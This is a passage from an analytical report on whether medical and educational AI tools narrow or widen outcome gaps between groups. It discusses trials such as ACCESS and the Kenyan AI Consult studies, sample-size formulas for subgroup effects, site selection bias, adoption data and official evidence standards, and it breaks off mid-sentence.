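The Kenyan evidence fits this pattern. In the second study, clinicians who used the tool wrote better notes, but there was no detectable difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly, gave malaria drugs wrongly, or diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these comparisons were small, so they could have missed real improvements. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of them as safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of these cases.

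Even good advice that a clinician follows may not change the patient's outcome. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham announcement that much of primary care deals with conditions that get better without treatment. A clinician who stops prescribing unnecessary antibiotics for colds has improved care, but the patients would have recovered either way.

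Final outcomes can also mislead, especially when they depend on what patients think of their care. In the first study, 7.9% of patients whose medicines the physicians had rated inappropriate went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were happier when they got the medicine they expected. A tool that reduced needless prescribing could therefore look worse on this measure.

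### An outcome built into the design

The ACCESS trial, which Digital Diagnostics' founder and colleagues have cited as proof that the company's AI eye test reduces health disparities, has a more basic problem with its main outcome. The trial (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*) randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes at two Johns Hopkins sites in Baltimore. The 81 in the AI group got the eye test at the clinic, and the other 83 got a referral to an eye specialist and a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered. About 35% of the participants were Black and 47% had Medicaid.

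All 81 people in the AI group completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group. These figures exclude one person who had joined another study. The AI group took the test at the visit where they joined the trial, and taking it counted as completing the examination. The referral group had to arrange and attend a separate appointment within six months. The AI group's rate could hardly have been much below 100% unless people changed their minds just after agreeing to take part.

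The informative result is therefore that only 22% of the referral group completed the examination. The researchers had expected about 60%, so the trial is good evidence that even a carefully explained referral often fails. The AI test is meant to remove the second trip, and it is reasonable to count that as a benefit. But a nurse who took the photographs and sent them to a human grader would also remove the second trip, and would presumably achieve a similar completion rate. The researchers considered using this kind of service as the comparison but chose referral because it is the standard of care. They recommend that future trials compare the AI test with the human-graded service.

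The secondary outcome was whether people went on to see an eye specialist. The reported rates were 64% in the AI group and 22% in the referral group, but these percentages have different denominators. The 64% is 16 of the 25 people whom the AI told they had signs of eye disease, while the 22% is 18 of all 82 people in the referral group. Counting all 81 people in the AI group, about a fifth of each group saw a specialist.

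The AI test did change who saw a specialist. None of the 18 people in the referral group who saw one had the disease. A retina specialist's review of the AI group's photographs implied that the test had caught every case and that about 10 of its 25 positive results were correct. If the disease was as common in the referral group, about 10 people there had it too, and it was still undetected six months later. This comparison is a better argument for the test than the 100% figure, though it rests on small numbers and on one specialist's reading of the same photographs.

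*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) identifies six studies, two of them randomised, that compared how often people followed up a referral with AI screening and with usual care. The largest gains, of 37 and 42 percentage points, came from the two studies (one of them the randomised ACCESS trial) where usual care was a referral without any screening first. The gains were smaller where usual care included photographs graded by people. In the other randomised trial, in Rwanda, all the participants had an AI reading that showed they needed a referral. They were randomly assigned to hear the result immediately or three to five days later, after a human grader had looked at the images. About 52% of the first group and 40% of the second attended. That 12-point gain measures the effect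 of a quick result, which a human grader at the clinic could also provide.

A trial in Tanzania should provide more evidence about patients' health. According to its protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, it will randomise 2,364 people and count how many of those who actually have diabetic retinopathy attend the eye clinic. Everyone has their retinas photographed, and the comparison group gets the results by phone, usually after two to four weeks. Joining the trial is not enough to reach the main outcome in either group.

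### "Care gap" and the gap between groups

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Finds AI–Driven Eye Exams Increase Screening Rates for Youth with Diabetes* (2024) says that the technology may close "care gaps" among young people from racial and ethnic minorities. In American health care, a care gap is a recommended test or treatment that a patient has not had, and it closes when that patient receives it, regardless of what happens to other patients. "Closing care gaps" is easy to misread as reducing the difference between groups.

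The trial's figures don't show that Black patients gained more from the AI test than white patients. In the referral group, about 31% of Black participants completed the examination, compared with about 14% of white participants. Everyone in the AI group completed it, so the AI test raised completion by about 69 points among Black participants and 86 points among white participants. The difference between these gains could be due to chance. Completion in the referral group was similar for people with and without Medicaid.

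Before the trial, 22 of the 58 Black participants had never had a diabetic eye examination, compared with 6 of the 86 white participants. The researchers traced most of this gap to Black participants having had diabetes for a shorter time. Among the 25 people with a positive AI result, those who did not see a specialist were more likely to be Black and to have Medicaid. The numbers are too small to be reliable, but they suggest that a gap the test removes in screening could reappear in follow-up care.

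The National Eye Institute and a diabetes charity funded the ACCESS trial, and Digital Diagnostics supplied the AI readings free. Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, helped design the trial and write the paper but had no access to the data. Wolf, Channa and colleagues are mostly cautious in their claims about equity, writing that the test "could have the potential to reduce health disparities".

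### How many people a claim about a gap needs

Neither Kenyan study can show whether AI narrowed a gap. Both took place in a single network, and neither reports effects by patients' income. Even if they did, a trial large enough to detect an average effect is nearly always too small to detect a difference in effect between two groups.

Suppose a trial has N participants, half of whom get the system by chance, and that outcomes vary with a standard deviation of σ in every group. The average effect is the difference between two averages, each based on N/2 people. The variance of that estimate (the square of its standard error) is

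σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.

Now let p be the disadvantaged group's share of the participants. Its effect, T_D, comes from only pN people, so its variance is 4σ²/(pN). The advantaged group's effect, T_A, has variance 4σ²/((1 − p)N). The change in the gap is T_A − T_D, and its variance is the sum of the two:

4σ²/(pN) + 4σ²/((1 − p)N) = (4σ²/N) × 1/(p(1 − p)).

If p is the share of participants who belong to the disadvantaged group, a trial needs 1/(p(1 − p)) times as many people to estimate the change in the gap between the two groups as precisely as the average effect. It needs four times as many if the groups are equal in size, and about 11 times as many if one participant in ten belongs to the disadvantaged group.

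These multiples apply when the difference between the two groups' effects is as large as the average effect. If a reading tutor raises pass rates by 5 points on average in a trial with groups of equal size, one group would have to gain 7.5 points and the other 2.5. A difference half as large, such as 6.25 points against 3.75, is more plausible, and detecting it would again quadruple the required sample.

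| Disadvantaged group's share of participants | Sample needed if the difference is as large as the average effect | Sample needed if it is half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 30% | 5 times | 19 times |
| 20% | 6 times | 25 times |
| 10% | 11 times | 44 times |

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains the 16 in the top row. Its example is a study with 80% power to detect an average effect, where the effect differs between men and women by half that amount. With that power, the true average effect is about 2.8 standard errors. The difference is half as large and its standard error is twice as big, so it is only 0.7 standard errors, and the study has about 10% power to detect it.

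A trial too small to detect a difference reliably can mislead even when its result is significant. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true difference is only 0.7 standard errors, every significant estimate will either be at least 2.8 times too large or have the wrong sign. This is a reason for caution about large subgroup results, such as the 14-point change in Georgia State's graduation gap in the MAAPS trial.

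The Kenyan trial planned to enrol 9,000 patients, enough to detect a one-percentage-point fall in treatment failure. If one patient in ten were poor, detecting a one-point difference between the tool's benefit to poor patients and its benefit to everyone else would take about 100,000 patients.

That figure is only approximate for a trial that randomises clinicians. If every clinician sees both rich and poor patients, a clinician's general skill affects both groups and largely cancels out when researchers compare them, so the trial may need fewer people. If rich and poor patients go to different clinics, the trial may need many more.

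A trial too small to compare groups will usually find no significant difference between them, and researchers and companies can easily mistake that for evidence that a system works equally well for everyone. Agweyu and colleagues report no evidence that the tool's effect varied by age, type of condition, or time of visit, but they advise caution. Only 356 patients came at night, and at the trial's overall rate about 7 of them would have had a treatment failure. A comparison with so few failures could miss even a large difference.

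### Trials that could settle it

Researchers can test whether an AI system helps a disadvantaged group more than others with a smaller sample if they recruit more of that group than its share of the population. When the group makes up a tenth of the sample, detecting a difference in effect between the groups takes about 11 times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size. Raising the group's share of the sample to a half cuts this to 4 times. The trial's average effect then no longer describes the population, but researchers can correct this by weighting each group's result by its share of the population.

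Good baseline data also reduce the number of participants a trial needs, particularly in schools. If pupils' earlier test scores explain 70% of the variation in their later ones, adjusting for them leaves only 30% of the variation, and the trial needs about 30% as many pupils. Adjustment helps less with rare events such as treatment failure, which are hard to predict from existing records.

Gaps in process measures are much easier to detect than gaps in health outcomes because the effects can be so large. A trial with the same design as ACCESS would need only about 400 people to confirm a 17-point difference in completion between Black and white participants, like the one in the ACCESS referral group. A claim about a gap in testing can therefore often be checked in one clinic system, while a similar claim about vision or survival may need more patients than any trial can recruit.

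A much smaller trial is enough if only the disadvantaged group gets the system and nothing spills over to the advantaged group. T_A, the effect on the advantaged group, is then zero, and the gap narrows by T_D, the effect on the disadvantaged group. A trial entirely within the disadvantaged group can estimate T_D. This condition may not hold for Penda, even though most of its clinics are in low- and middle-income areas. The model costs four cents a patient, so hospitals that treat richer people in Nairobi could easily afford a similar tool, and T_A would then no longer be zero.

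## Data on which places and people adopt AI

A randomised trial can correctly measure a system's effect at the clinics or schools that took part and still mislead a government that wants to introduce it everywhere. Other clinics and schools may benefit less, and some, often those that serve poorer people, may never get the system. The best measurement of how much less other sites benefit comes from a programme that did not involve AI.

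### A programme whose effect shrank as it spread

Opower, an American company, worked with electricity suppliers to send households letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to use less. Leaving a random group of households off a mailing list is easy, so Opower ran nearly every programme as a randomised trial. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households and 58 suppliers, to test whether the early results predicted the later ones.

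At the first ten sites, with about 508,000 households, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott used two methods to predict the effect at the next 101 sites, adjusting for household differences such as home size and electric heating. The actual average there was 1.26%. The predictions were 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high, overstating the effect by about one third and one half respectively. For a national programme, that error would amount to $560 million to $920 million of electricity in the first year.

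Each of the ten early trials correctly estimated the effect at its own site. The error came from site selection bias, because the sites that went first were unusual. Suppliers tended to start with the customers who used the most electricity and could therefore cut the most. Richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to buy the programme, and their residents responded to it more. For-profit suppliers mostly waited until others had shown that it worked, and their customers saved less electricity.

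Adjusting for the households' characteristics did not fix the problem, and one method made it worse. It predicted a larger effect at the later sites because they had more homes with electric heating, which save more, but the true effect there was smaller. A company could make the same mistake with a medical AI system if it reweighted a trial's patients to match the national population, because reweighting corrects for differences between patients but not between clinics.

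Allcott still supports using trials. In the Opower data, randomised results from other sites predicted a site's effect better than a non-randomised estimate from the site itself. Opower is only one case, and a favourable one for prediction, because its letters are much the same everywhere. The effect of an AI system also depends on staff, computers and what happens after it gives advice, so it probably varies more from place to place.

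### The places that host studies

Allcott also compared American hospitals that had hosted a clinical trial with those that never had. Of 4,653 hospitals, 1,722 had hosted a trial of a drug and 1,265 a trial of a procedure. The hospitals with trials were larger, had more advanced technology, and were more often in cities and in counties with higher incomes and more education.

Where a treatment is used can matter a great deal to patients. In the 1990s, two large trials of an operation on the main artery in the neck admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After the trials found that the operation worked, the number performed nearly doubled. Later research found that patients at hospitals outside the trials were significantly more likely to die, and that some of them might have done better with drugs.

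Studies of AI have similar limits. Both Kenyan trials of AI Consult took place in one clinic network, and the MAAPS advising programme raised graduation rates only at Georgia State, the university that had developed the approach. In their November 2026 review, Fesler and colleagues count only five American school studies among the new papers on AI tools for students, and they warn against generalising the findings to American schools as a whole.

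Site selection bias can also make a system look less useful than it would be elsewhere. Allcott points out that innovative organisations may already run many similar programmes, so one more adds little. An AI eye test might raise testing more at a rural clinic with no eye specialist nearby than it did at Johns Hopkins. But it might prevent less blindness there, because the patients it identifies would have nowhere to go for treatment.

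### Adding reach to the gap formula

If every place has a system, the gap changes by T_A − T_D. In a real rollout only some places have it. Let a_A and a_D be the shares of the advantaged and disadvantaged groups that the system reaches, and let T_A and T_D now be the average effects among the people reached. If the system does nothing for anybody else, the gap changes by

(a_A × T_A) − (a_D × T_D).

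Suppose a reading tutor raises the pass rate of low-income pupils by 8 points and that of richer pupils by 4 points in the schools that have it. A trial in those schools would correctly find that the tutor narrows the gap by 4 points. But if 60% of richer pupils and 20% of low-income pupils attend such schools, the change in the national gap is

(0.60 × 4) − (0.20 × 8) = 2.4 − 1.6 = +0.8 points.

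The gap grows even though the tutor helps low-income pupils twice as much as richer pupils. It narrows only if a_D/a_A is greater than T_A/T_D, which here means that low-income pupils must be more than half as likely as richer pupils to have the tutor. The table shows an invented rollout of the same tutor.

| Stage of the rollout | Richer pupils reached | Low-income pupils reached | Change in the gap, in points |
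|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 20% | +0.8 |
| Middle | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| Late | 90% | 70% | −2.0 |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | −4.0 |

A system can therefore widen a gap for years before narrowing it. Whether the gap ever narrows depends on whether the poorer schools catch up in adopting the system.

Site selection bias adds to the problem. Opower's letters had about a quarter less effect at the later sites than at the first ten. If the tutor's effect on low-income pupils were also a quarter smaller in an ordinary school, 6 points instead of 8, the gap would grow by 1.2 points in the early stage instead of 0.8.

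The same formula applies to the Johns Hopkins result. Testing at the AI clinics rose by 12.8 points among Black patients and 5.5 points among white patients, a difference of 7.3 points. If 10% of Black patients and 20% of white patients nationally attended a clinic with the system, and the effects were the same everywhere, the national gap would move in Black patients' favour by about 0.2 points (1.28 − 1.10), compared with 7.3 points at the AI clinics.

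The shares and the effects have to describe the same people. If a is the share of patients whose clinic has the system, T has to be the average effect on all patients at those clinics, including those who never take the test. If a is the share who take the test, T has to be the effect on them. Multiplying the share of patients whose clinic has the system by the effect on those who take the test makes the system look better than it is.

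Chen and Chen describe a version of this mistake in eye screening. Accuracy studies usually count only the photographs that the software can read, but a screening programme is responsible for everyone with diabetes. Cataracts, small pupils and poor imaging conditions produce unreadable photographs, and may be more common in groups that already have less access to care. A programme that leaves patients with unreadable photographs out of its figures would overstate a_D in particular.

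### Where American clinics bill for AI

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, used insurance records to find where clinics and hospitals use medical AI. Some of the standard codes that American providers use to bill insurers apply only to AI services. The researchers identified 16 such services and searched for them in 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023. Of the 22,704 zip codes (postal areas) they included, 2,182 had at least one bill for AI.

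| Type of area | Share with at least one AI bill | Share in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Has an academic hospital | 71% | 9% |
| Metropolitan | 14% | 3% |
| Median household income above $100,000 | 18% | 9% |

Areas with an academic hospital were about eight times as likely as other areas to have an AI bill. The paper gives the figure as "17 times more likely", but 17 is an odds ratio, which is much larger than the ratio of the shares when the shares are high. The 17 can't be the ratio of the shares, because 9% of other areas had an AI bill and 17 times 9% is 153%.

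Based on the raw shares, the odds of having an AI bill were about 2.2 times as high in high-income areas. The ratio fell to 1.45 in the paper's regression, which adjusted for academic hospitals and metropolitan location. This suggests that much of the difference by income arises because richer areas tend to be in or near cities with large teaching hospitals.

These figures can't go straight into the formula as a_A and a_D. An area counted as having AI after a single bill, so places with many patients were more likely to qualify. The records show where the service was billed, and a poor patient may travel to a hospital in a richer district. Most of the claims came from commercial health plans, so the data include few patients on Medicaid. They also miss AI that has no billing code of its own, which includes much of the AI in radiology. About three-quarters of the AI claims were for one analysis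 of heart scans, so the pattern may partly reflect where people get heart scans. Wu and colleagues say that differences in adoption do not necessarily mean differences in health outcomes.

Prices may help explain the pattern. In 2021 Medicare, the public insurance for older people, paid $45.36 for an AI eye test. The private insurer Anthem had negotiated a median rate of $127.81 in California and New York, so a clinic whose patients mostly have private insurance could earn nearly three times as much for the same test. Wu and colleagues cite researchers who argue that some clinics may lose money on every patient they test. Clinics with little money to spare would be least able to afford those losses.

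Payment rules are probably not the only cause. Wu and colleagues also cite a survey from the Netherlands, where nearly everyone has health insurance. It found that 57% of academic hospitals used AI clinically, compared with 14% of general hospitals. However, the survey did not compare hospitals by how rich their patients were.

### Who uses generative AI

AI use differs widely by income, even though anybody with a phone can use a chatbot without relying on a hospital's or school's budget. In June 2025 the US Census Bureau asked people whether anybody in their household had used AI in the past two months. The share answering yes was 40.2% in households with incomes under $25,000 and 76.7% in those with $150,000 or more, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). It was 29.6% among people who had not finished high school, 46.1% among those with a high school diploma and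 55.8% among those with some college education. Richer households tend to be larger, which makes it more likely that somebody in them uses AI, so the income gap in individual use may be smaller.

Newer surveys give mixed evidence on whether such differences are shrinking. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the past week in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2025. Use grew in every demographic group, and the growth was striking among people of colour. The income gap, however, seems to be widening, at least among parents. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) describes a growing divide between 2025 and 2026, with higher-income parents using AI more and encouraging their children to use it more. It is based on Gates Foundation-funded surveys of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 teenagers.

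The RAND report by Diliberti and a colleague concludes that parents' habits are contributing to an income gap in teenagers' use of AI for schoolwork. A survey can't establish this, because richer teenagers may also attend schools that encourage AI or have friends who use it, and their parents' advice may have little to do with the gap.

The size of a gap also depends on how a survey measures use. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports that American men and women now use chatbots at similar rates, but men use them more often. If the benefit depends on regular use, as it did for pupils practising on Khan Academy, the share of people who have ever used a tool is a poor measure of who benefits.

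Adoption figures also go out of date quickly. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of American adults who used AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Yet the Pew Research Center (2026) reported in June that about one adult in four used chatbots daily and about half used them at all. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 65% had used a language model in the past week, well above Pew's figure for any use. These differences between surveys are as large as many differences between groups, so it is safer to compare groups within one survey than to take the figure for poor households from one and the figure for rich households from another.

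### An experiment in which everybody had the tool

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, measured how equal access to AI affects the productivity gap between more and less educated people. They recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina for an online task. Each participant got an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, studied several sources of information and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. The researchers randomly chose which participants could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The less educated group had finished high school but had completed less than half of a further degree, if any, and the more educated group had completed more than half of one.

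Without the assistant, the more educated group scored 0.548 SD higher than the less educated group. The assistant raised scores by 1.242 SD in the less educated group and 0.834 SD in the more educated group, cutting the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.139 SD. This is strong evidence that the assistant narrowed the gap on this task, because the researchers randomised access within both groups and designed the study to measure the difference.

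Immediately after the task, all participants answered further questions about it without AI, and some of the narrowing disappeared. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.171 SD higher than less educated people who had not, but still 0.200 SD lower than more educated people who had used it. From the chat records, the more educated participants also appear to have used the assistant somewhat more effectively, for example by giving it more detailed instructions.

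Cruces and colleagues warn that the consequences outside the experiment depend partly on which groups get access to AI and adopt it. According to the formula, the effects on the two groups would narrow the gap only if less educated people were more than about 67% as likely as more educated people to use the assistant (0.834 / 1.242). The table applies the experiment's effects to the American survey figures. It is only an illustration, because it mixes countries and uses household income as a stand-in for education in the middle row.

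| Shares using the assistant | More educated | Less educated | Gap on the task, in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0.55 |
| Everybody, as in the experiment | 100% | 100% | 0.14 |
| As in the richest and poorest American households | 77% | 40% | 0.69 |
| As among Americans with some college and with a high school diploma | 56% | 46% | 0.44 |

The same tool makes the gap larger in the third row and smaller in the fourth. The calculation also assumes that people who choose to use the assistant gain as much as those the researchers gave it to. The participants came from online survey panels and worked on their own computers, so the study probably included few people with little computer experience.

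AI does not always help the weaker group more, even with equal access. Cruces and colleagues cite a field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs in which AI business advice helped the stronger performers and harmed the weaker ones. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on AI at work and found the evidence on inequality inconclusive. Inexperienced workers tend to gain more on simple tasks, which are the subject of more than 70% of the experiments, but the results for complex tasks are mixed. They also note that few papers assess whether people adopt the tools.

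### Systems designed for poorer places

Developers can make adoption less unequal by redesigning a product so that poorer clinics can afford it, as Digital Diagnostics did with its eye test. The original version needs a tabletop camera, and Abràmoff and colleagues identified its cost, the space it takes up and the extra work as obstacles for clinics with few resources. The new version works with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye.

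The cheaper camera photographs a smaller area of the retina, so the test misses more disease. It detected 81.5% of the people with diabetic eye disease at eight primary care sites, compared with 87.2% for the original version in an earlier trial. The company's researchers calculate that the new version would still find more cases if clinics used it for at least 1.07 times as many people (87.2 / 81.5). For example, the original version would find about 262 of 300 people with eye disease, and the new version would have to test 321 people with the disease to find as many.

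That target is easy to reach if cost is the main obstacle. But Abràmoff and colleagues measured the test's accuracy, and the increase in adoption is a forecast. They say the study was not designed to test whether the new version improves equity. Richer clinics could buy the cheaper camera too, and if only poorer clinics used it, their patients would get the less sensitive test. That test missed 14 of the 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, although the researchers say none of the 14 needed immediate treatment.

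Governments can also put a system into the schools that poor children attend. *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) studies this approach in the Indian state of Rajasthan, using Mindspark, an older kind of adaptive software that sets exercises at each pupil's level. An earlier trial of Mindspark found large gains of 0.37 SD in maths and 0.23 SD in Hindi after four and a half months. But that trial gave the program to only 314 pupils, all from families who had volunteered, in special centres outside school, and this model was too expensive for the state to copy.

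The researchers, the state government and the developer therefore redesigned the programme for ordinary public schools. The software replaced between a quarter and a half of normal maths and Hindi lessons. Each school got a computer room and a modestly paid local assistant to look after it, and pupils shared computers when there were too few. The team ran a new randomised trial in 80 schools, 40 of which got the programme.

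After 18 months, pupils in the schools with Mindspark were 0.22 SD ahead in maths and 0.20 SD ahead in Hindi. The programme ran four times as long as in the first trial and produced smaller gains, but it was twice as cost-effective. Pupils gained about the same regardless of family socioeconomic status, so the programme would not have changed the gap between richer and poorer pupils within these schools. It could narrow the gap between public schools, where most of the poorest children are, and private schools, as long as private schools did not adopt something similar. The model has since spread to more than 2,000 public schools.

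In the third year, the team tried to save money by sharing one assistant among three or four schools. Pupils spent less time on the software, and the estimated gains fell, though this estimate does not come from a randomised comparison. Neither decline would have appeared in a count of schools with Mindspark.

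## Standards of evidence for claims used in policy

Researchers tested Mindspark in a randomised trial in ordinary public schools before it spread to more than 2,000 of them. Funders and governments often commit to an AI system before they have this kind of evidence, as they did with a recent programme to bring AI to clinics in Africa.

### Horizon1000

On 20 January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, which aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes a commitment of $50 million "in funding, technology, and technical support", so part of it is not cash. *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* (Jerving, 2026) gives the sum as "up to" $50 million and lists Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries.

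The reasons given for the programme are about need. In *Expanding access to health care through AI*, Gates writes that sub-Saharan Africa is short of nearly 6 million health workers. Rwanda has about one health worker per 1,000 people, the World Health Organization recommends about four, and at the current pace Rwanda would take 180 years to reach that level. Gates adds that poor-quality care contributes to 6 to 8 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. These figures are good reasons to help, but they support hiring nurses as much as buying software. Neither announcement cites a study of an AI tool's effect on patients or describes a comparison group for the 1,000 clinics. OpenAI does call the programme a pilot and promises to learn openly from it.

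By January 2026, the first Kenyan study of AI Consult had been public for six months. It found fewer errors in clinicians' records but no significant difference in patient outcomes. The results of a second Kenyan study of the same tool were public by 19 March, when Okumu (2026), in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, pointed out that the two studies had reached different results. The second study was probably the trial that measured treatment failure. If so, the Gates Foundation paid for it and may have known the result before the public did. The Kenyan results are only indirect evidence about Horizon1000, because the announcements don't commit the programme to a particular tool.

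Fortune (2026) presented the programme as a major effort to close the global health equity gap. The announcements are more modest, and Gates argues that poor countries shouldn't have to wait decades for new technology. Whether the gap between Rwanda and richer countries narrows depends on T_A as well as T_D, and richer countries are adopting AI too.

The sums have since grown. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years, and it published a report on how to make AI narrow the gaps between the richest and poorest people (allAfrica, *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI*, 2026). Mark Suzman, its chief executive, told Bishop that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health (*Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, 2026).

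### What the rules ask for

As of December 2026, none of the main official standards requires a randomised trial for a claim that an AI system narrowed a gap, and only a few address gaps at all.

The most explicit standard is in NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, last updated in 2022). A company that claims its product addresses a health inequality should show evidence that the product either helps to challenge inequalities or improves access for hard-to-reach groups. Better access for one group is therefore enough, regardless of the effect on others. NICE does not specify a study design for this evidence, and a company whose product is still in an early evidence-gathering programme can submit a plan to collect the evidence.

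NICE's rules on study design are separate from its standard on inequality and depend on what the product does. For software that treats a condition, NICE wants at least one high-quality experiment or quasi-experiment, and prefers a randomised trial where suitable. For software that diagnoses a condition, accuracy studies can be enough, although NICE warns that accuracy alone doesn't show that a test is useful. So an AI eye test could meet the standard on effectiveness with an accuracy study and the standard on inequality with figures on access.

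The framework is voluntary, but funders can adopt it, as NHS England did for a health care AI award. NICE also plans to assess devices and digital tools by the standards it uses for medicines, according to Healthcare Management's *NICE expands HealthTech evaluations*. The expanded programme is partly meant to spread new technology more evenly across NHS regions, which addresses a gap in adoption, not in health.

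The British government gives the most detailed advice on method. HM Treasury's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) advises evaluators to consider an experiment first and look for other designs once they have ruled it out. They should plan samples large enough to compare the effects on important groups, recruiting extra people from small groups if necessary. The guidance also notes that AI may reduce differences between groups, because a well-trained system may be less biased than the person it assists.

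An invented example from HM Treasury shows how an evaluation can miss harm to applicants. A department gives half of its grant officers an AI system that flags possible fraud, and each half assesses about 20,000 applications. Officers with the system reject 10% of applications and the others reject 5%, so the AI group rejects 1,000 more. The share of rejected applicants who win an appeal is the same in both groups, which HM Treasury takes as a sign that the system did not lead officers to reject more legitimate applications. But if that share is 4%, 40 people win an appeal without the system and 80 with it. Appeals also miss people who were wrongly rejected and never appealed. If poorer applicants are less likely to appeal, this measure would hide a widening gap.

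Police guidance in England and Wales comes closest to addressing gaps between groups. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* suggests that evaluators look at whether a tool appears to "reduce, replicate or amplify" racial disproportion in policing.

American education law sorts programmes into four tiers by strength of evidence, as quoted on the website of IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education. The evidence is "strong" if at least one well-run experiment found a statistically significant gain in a relevant outcome, "moderate" if a quasi-experiment did, and "promising" if a correlational study with statistical controls for selection bias did. The fourth tier requires only a research-based rationale. Federal school-improvement money can pay only for programmes in the top three tiers, according to State of Oklahoma's *What is an Evidence-Based Practice (EBP)?* (2026).

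Under the Every Student Succeeds Act, a comparison of heavy and light users with statistical controls could qualify as "promising" evidence. The act's tiers require a significant effect from "at least one" study. American Institutes for Research's *Every Student Succeeds Act Evidence Requirements Across Federal Programs* (2019) also lists the condition that causal studies show no overriding negative effects, but a study that found no effect isn't negative. A company with one significant gain and several trials that found no effect could therefore still reach the top tier. The tiers also concern pupils' outcomes in general, so a program that helped richer pupils more than poorer ones could qualify.

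*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), sets the current rules for federal agencies. The rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that states the expected benefit compared with its existing process. The agency can support that benefit with either specific metrics or "qualitative analysis". A reviewer who did not work on the system must comment, but that reviewer belongs to the same agency. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements.

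The current OMB memo requires agencies to plan for possible unlawful discrimination, but not to find out whether a gap narrowed. Its 2024 predecessor required them to assess an AI system's effect on equity and fairness before using it in decisions that affect people's rights, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*. Agencies must still protect civil rights, so Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating AI in the US Government* goes too far in arguing that civil rights considerations, along with equity, are "gone" from the new version.

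Whether an AI system is classed as high-impact depends largely on what counts as a principal basis for a decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The memo covers only federal agencies, so it doesn't govern how a school district, a hospital group or Allegheny County uses its own systems.

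Reporting guidelines apply once someone has decided to run a trial. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the main guideline for randomised trials, adds 14 items about the AI, such as which version the researchers used, how they handled unusable data and what people did with the output. None of the 14 concerns effects on different groups. CONSORT-Equity, from 2017, is for trials that bear on fairness between groups. Authors who follow it describe participants' social circumstances and report any analysis of effects on equity. Researchers who use a trial to claim that AI narrowed a gap should follow both.

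| Standard | Who has to follow it | Is a randomised trial necessary? | Evidence on gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE's framework | Nobody, unless a buyer or funder insists | No, but preferred for treatments | Needed for claims about inequality, but better access is enough |
| HM Treasury's guidance | Nobody strictly, but it is official advice to government evaluators | No, but the first option to consider | Samples large enough to compare groups |
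| US education tiers | Schools and districts spending certain federal money | Only for the top tier | None |
| OMB's 2025 memo | Federal agencies | No | None, apart from checks for unlawful discrimination |
| CONSORT-AI | Authors, if a journal insists | It covers only trials | None |
| CONSORT-Equity | Authors, if a journal insists | It covers only trials | Any analyses of effects on equity |

### The record when trials followed

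The best argument for requiring randomised evidence is that trials have found much smaller effects than earlier, weaker studies suggested. Zearn's own comparisons of heavy and light users suggested gains of 0.27 to 0.40 SD, roughly four to six times the 0.07 SD found in the randomised trial. Georgia State's rise in graduation rates inspired a trial of advising at 11 universities, which found no overall effect.

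Some of this shrinkage may have other causes, such as the Zearn trial's inclusion of pupils who hardly used the program. The cases in which someone later ran a trial may also be unrepresentative. Neither trial found overall harm, so the record supports discounting observational estimates more than it supports ignoring them. If a product would still be worth its price with a quarter of the claimed effect, a buyer may not need a trial.

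That kind of discount doesn't work for claims about gaps. Suppose an observational study gets the effect on the advantaged group wrong by b_A and the effect on the disadvantaged group wrong by b_D. Its estimate of the change in the gap is then

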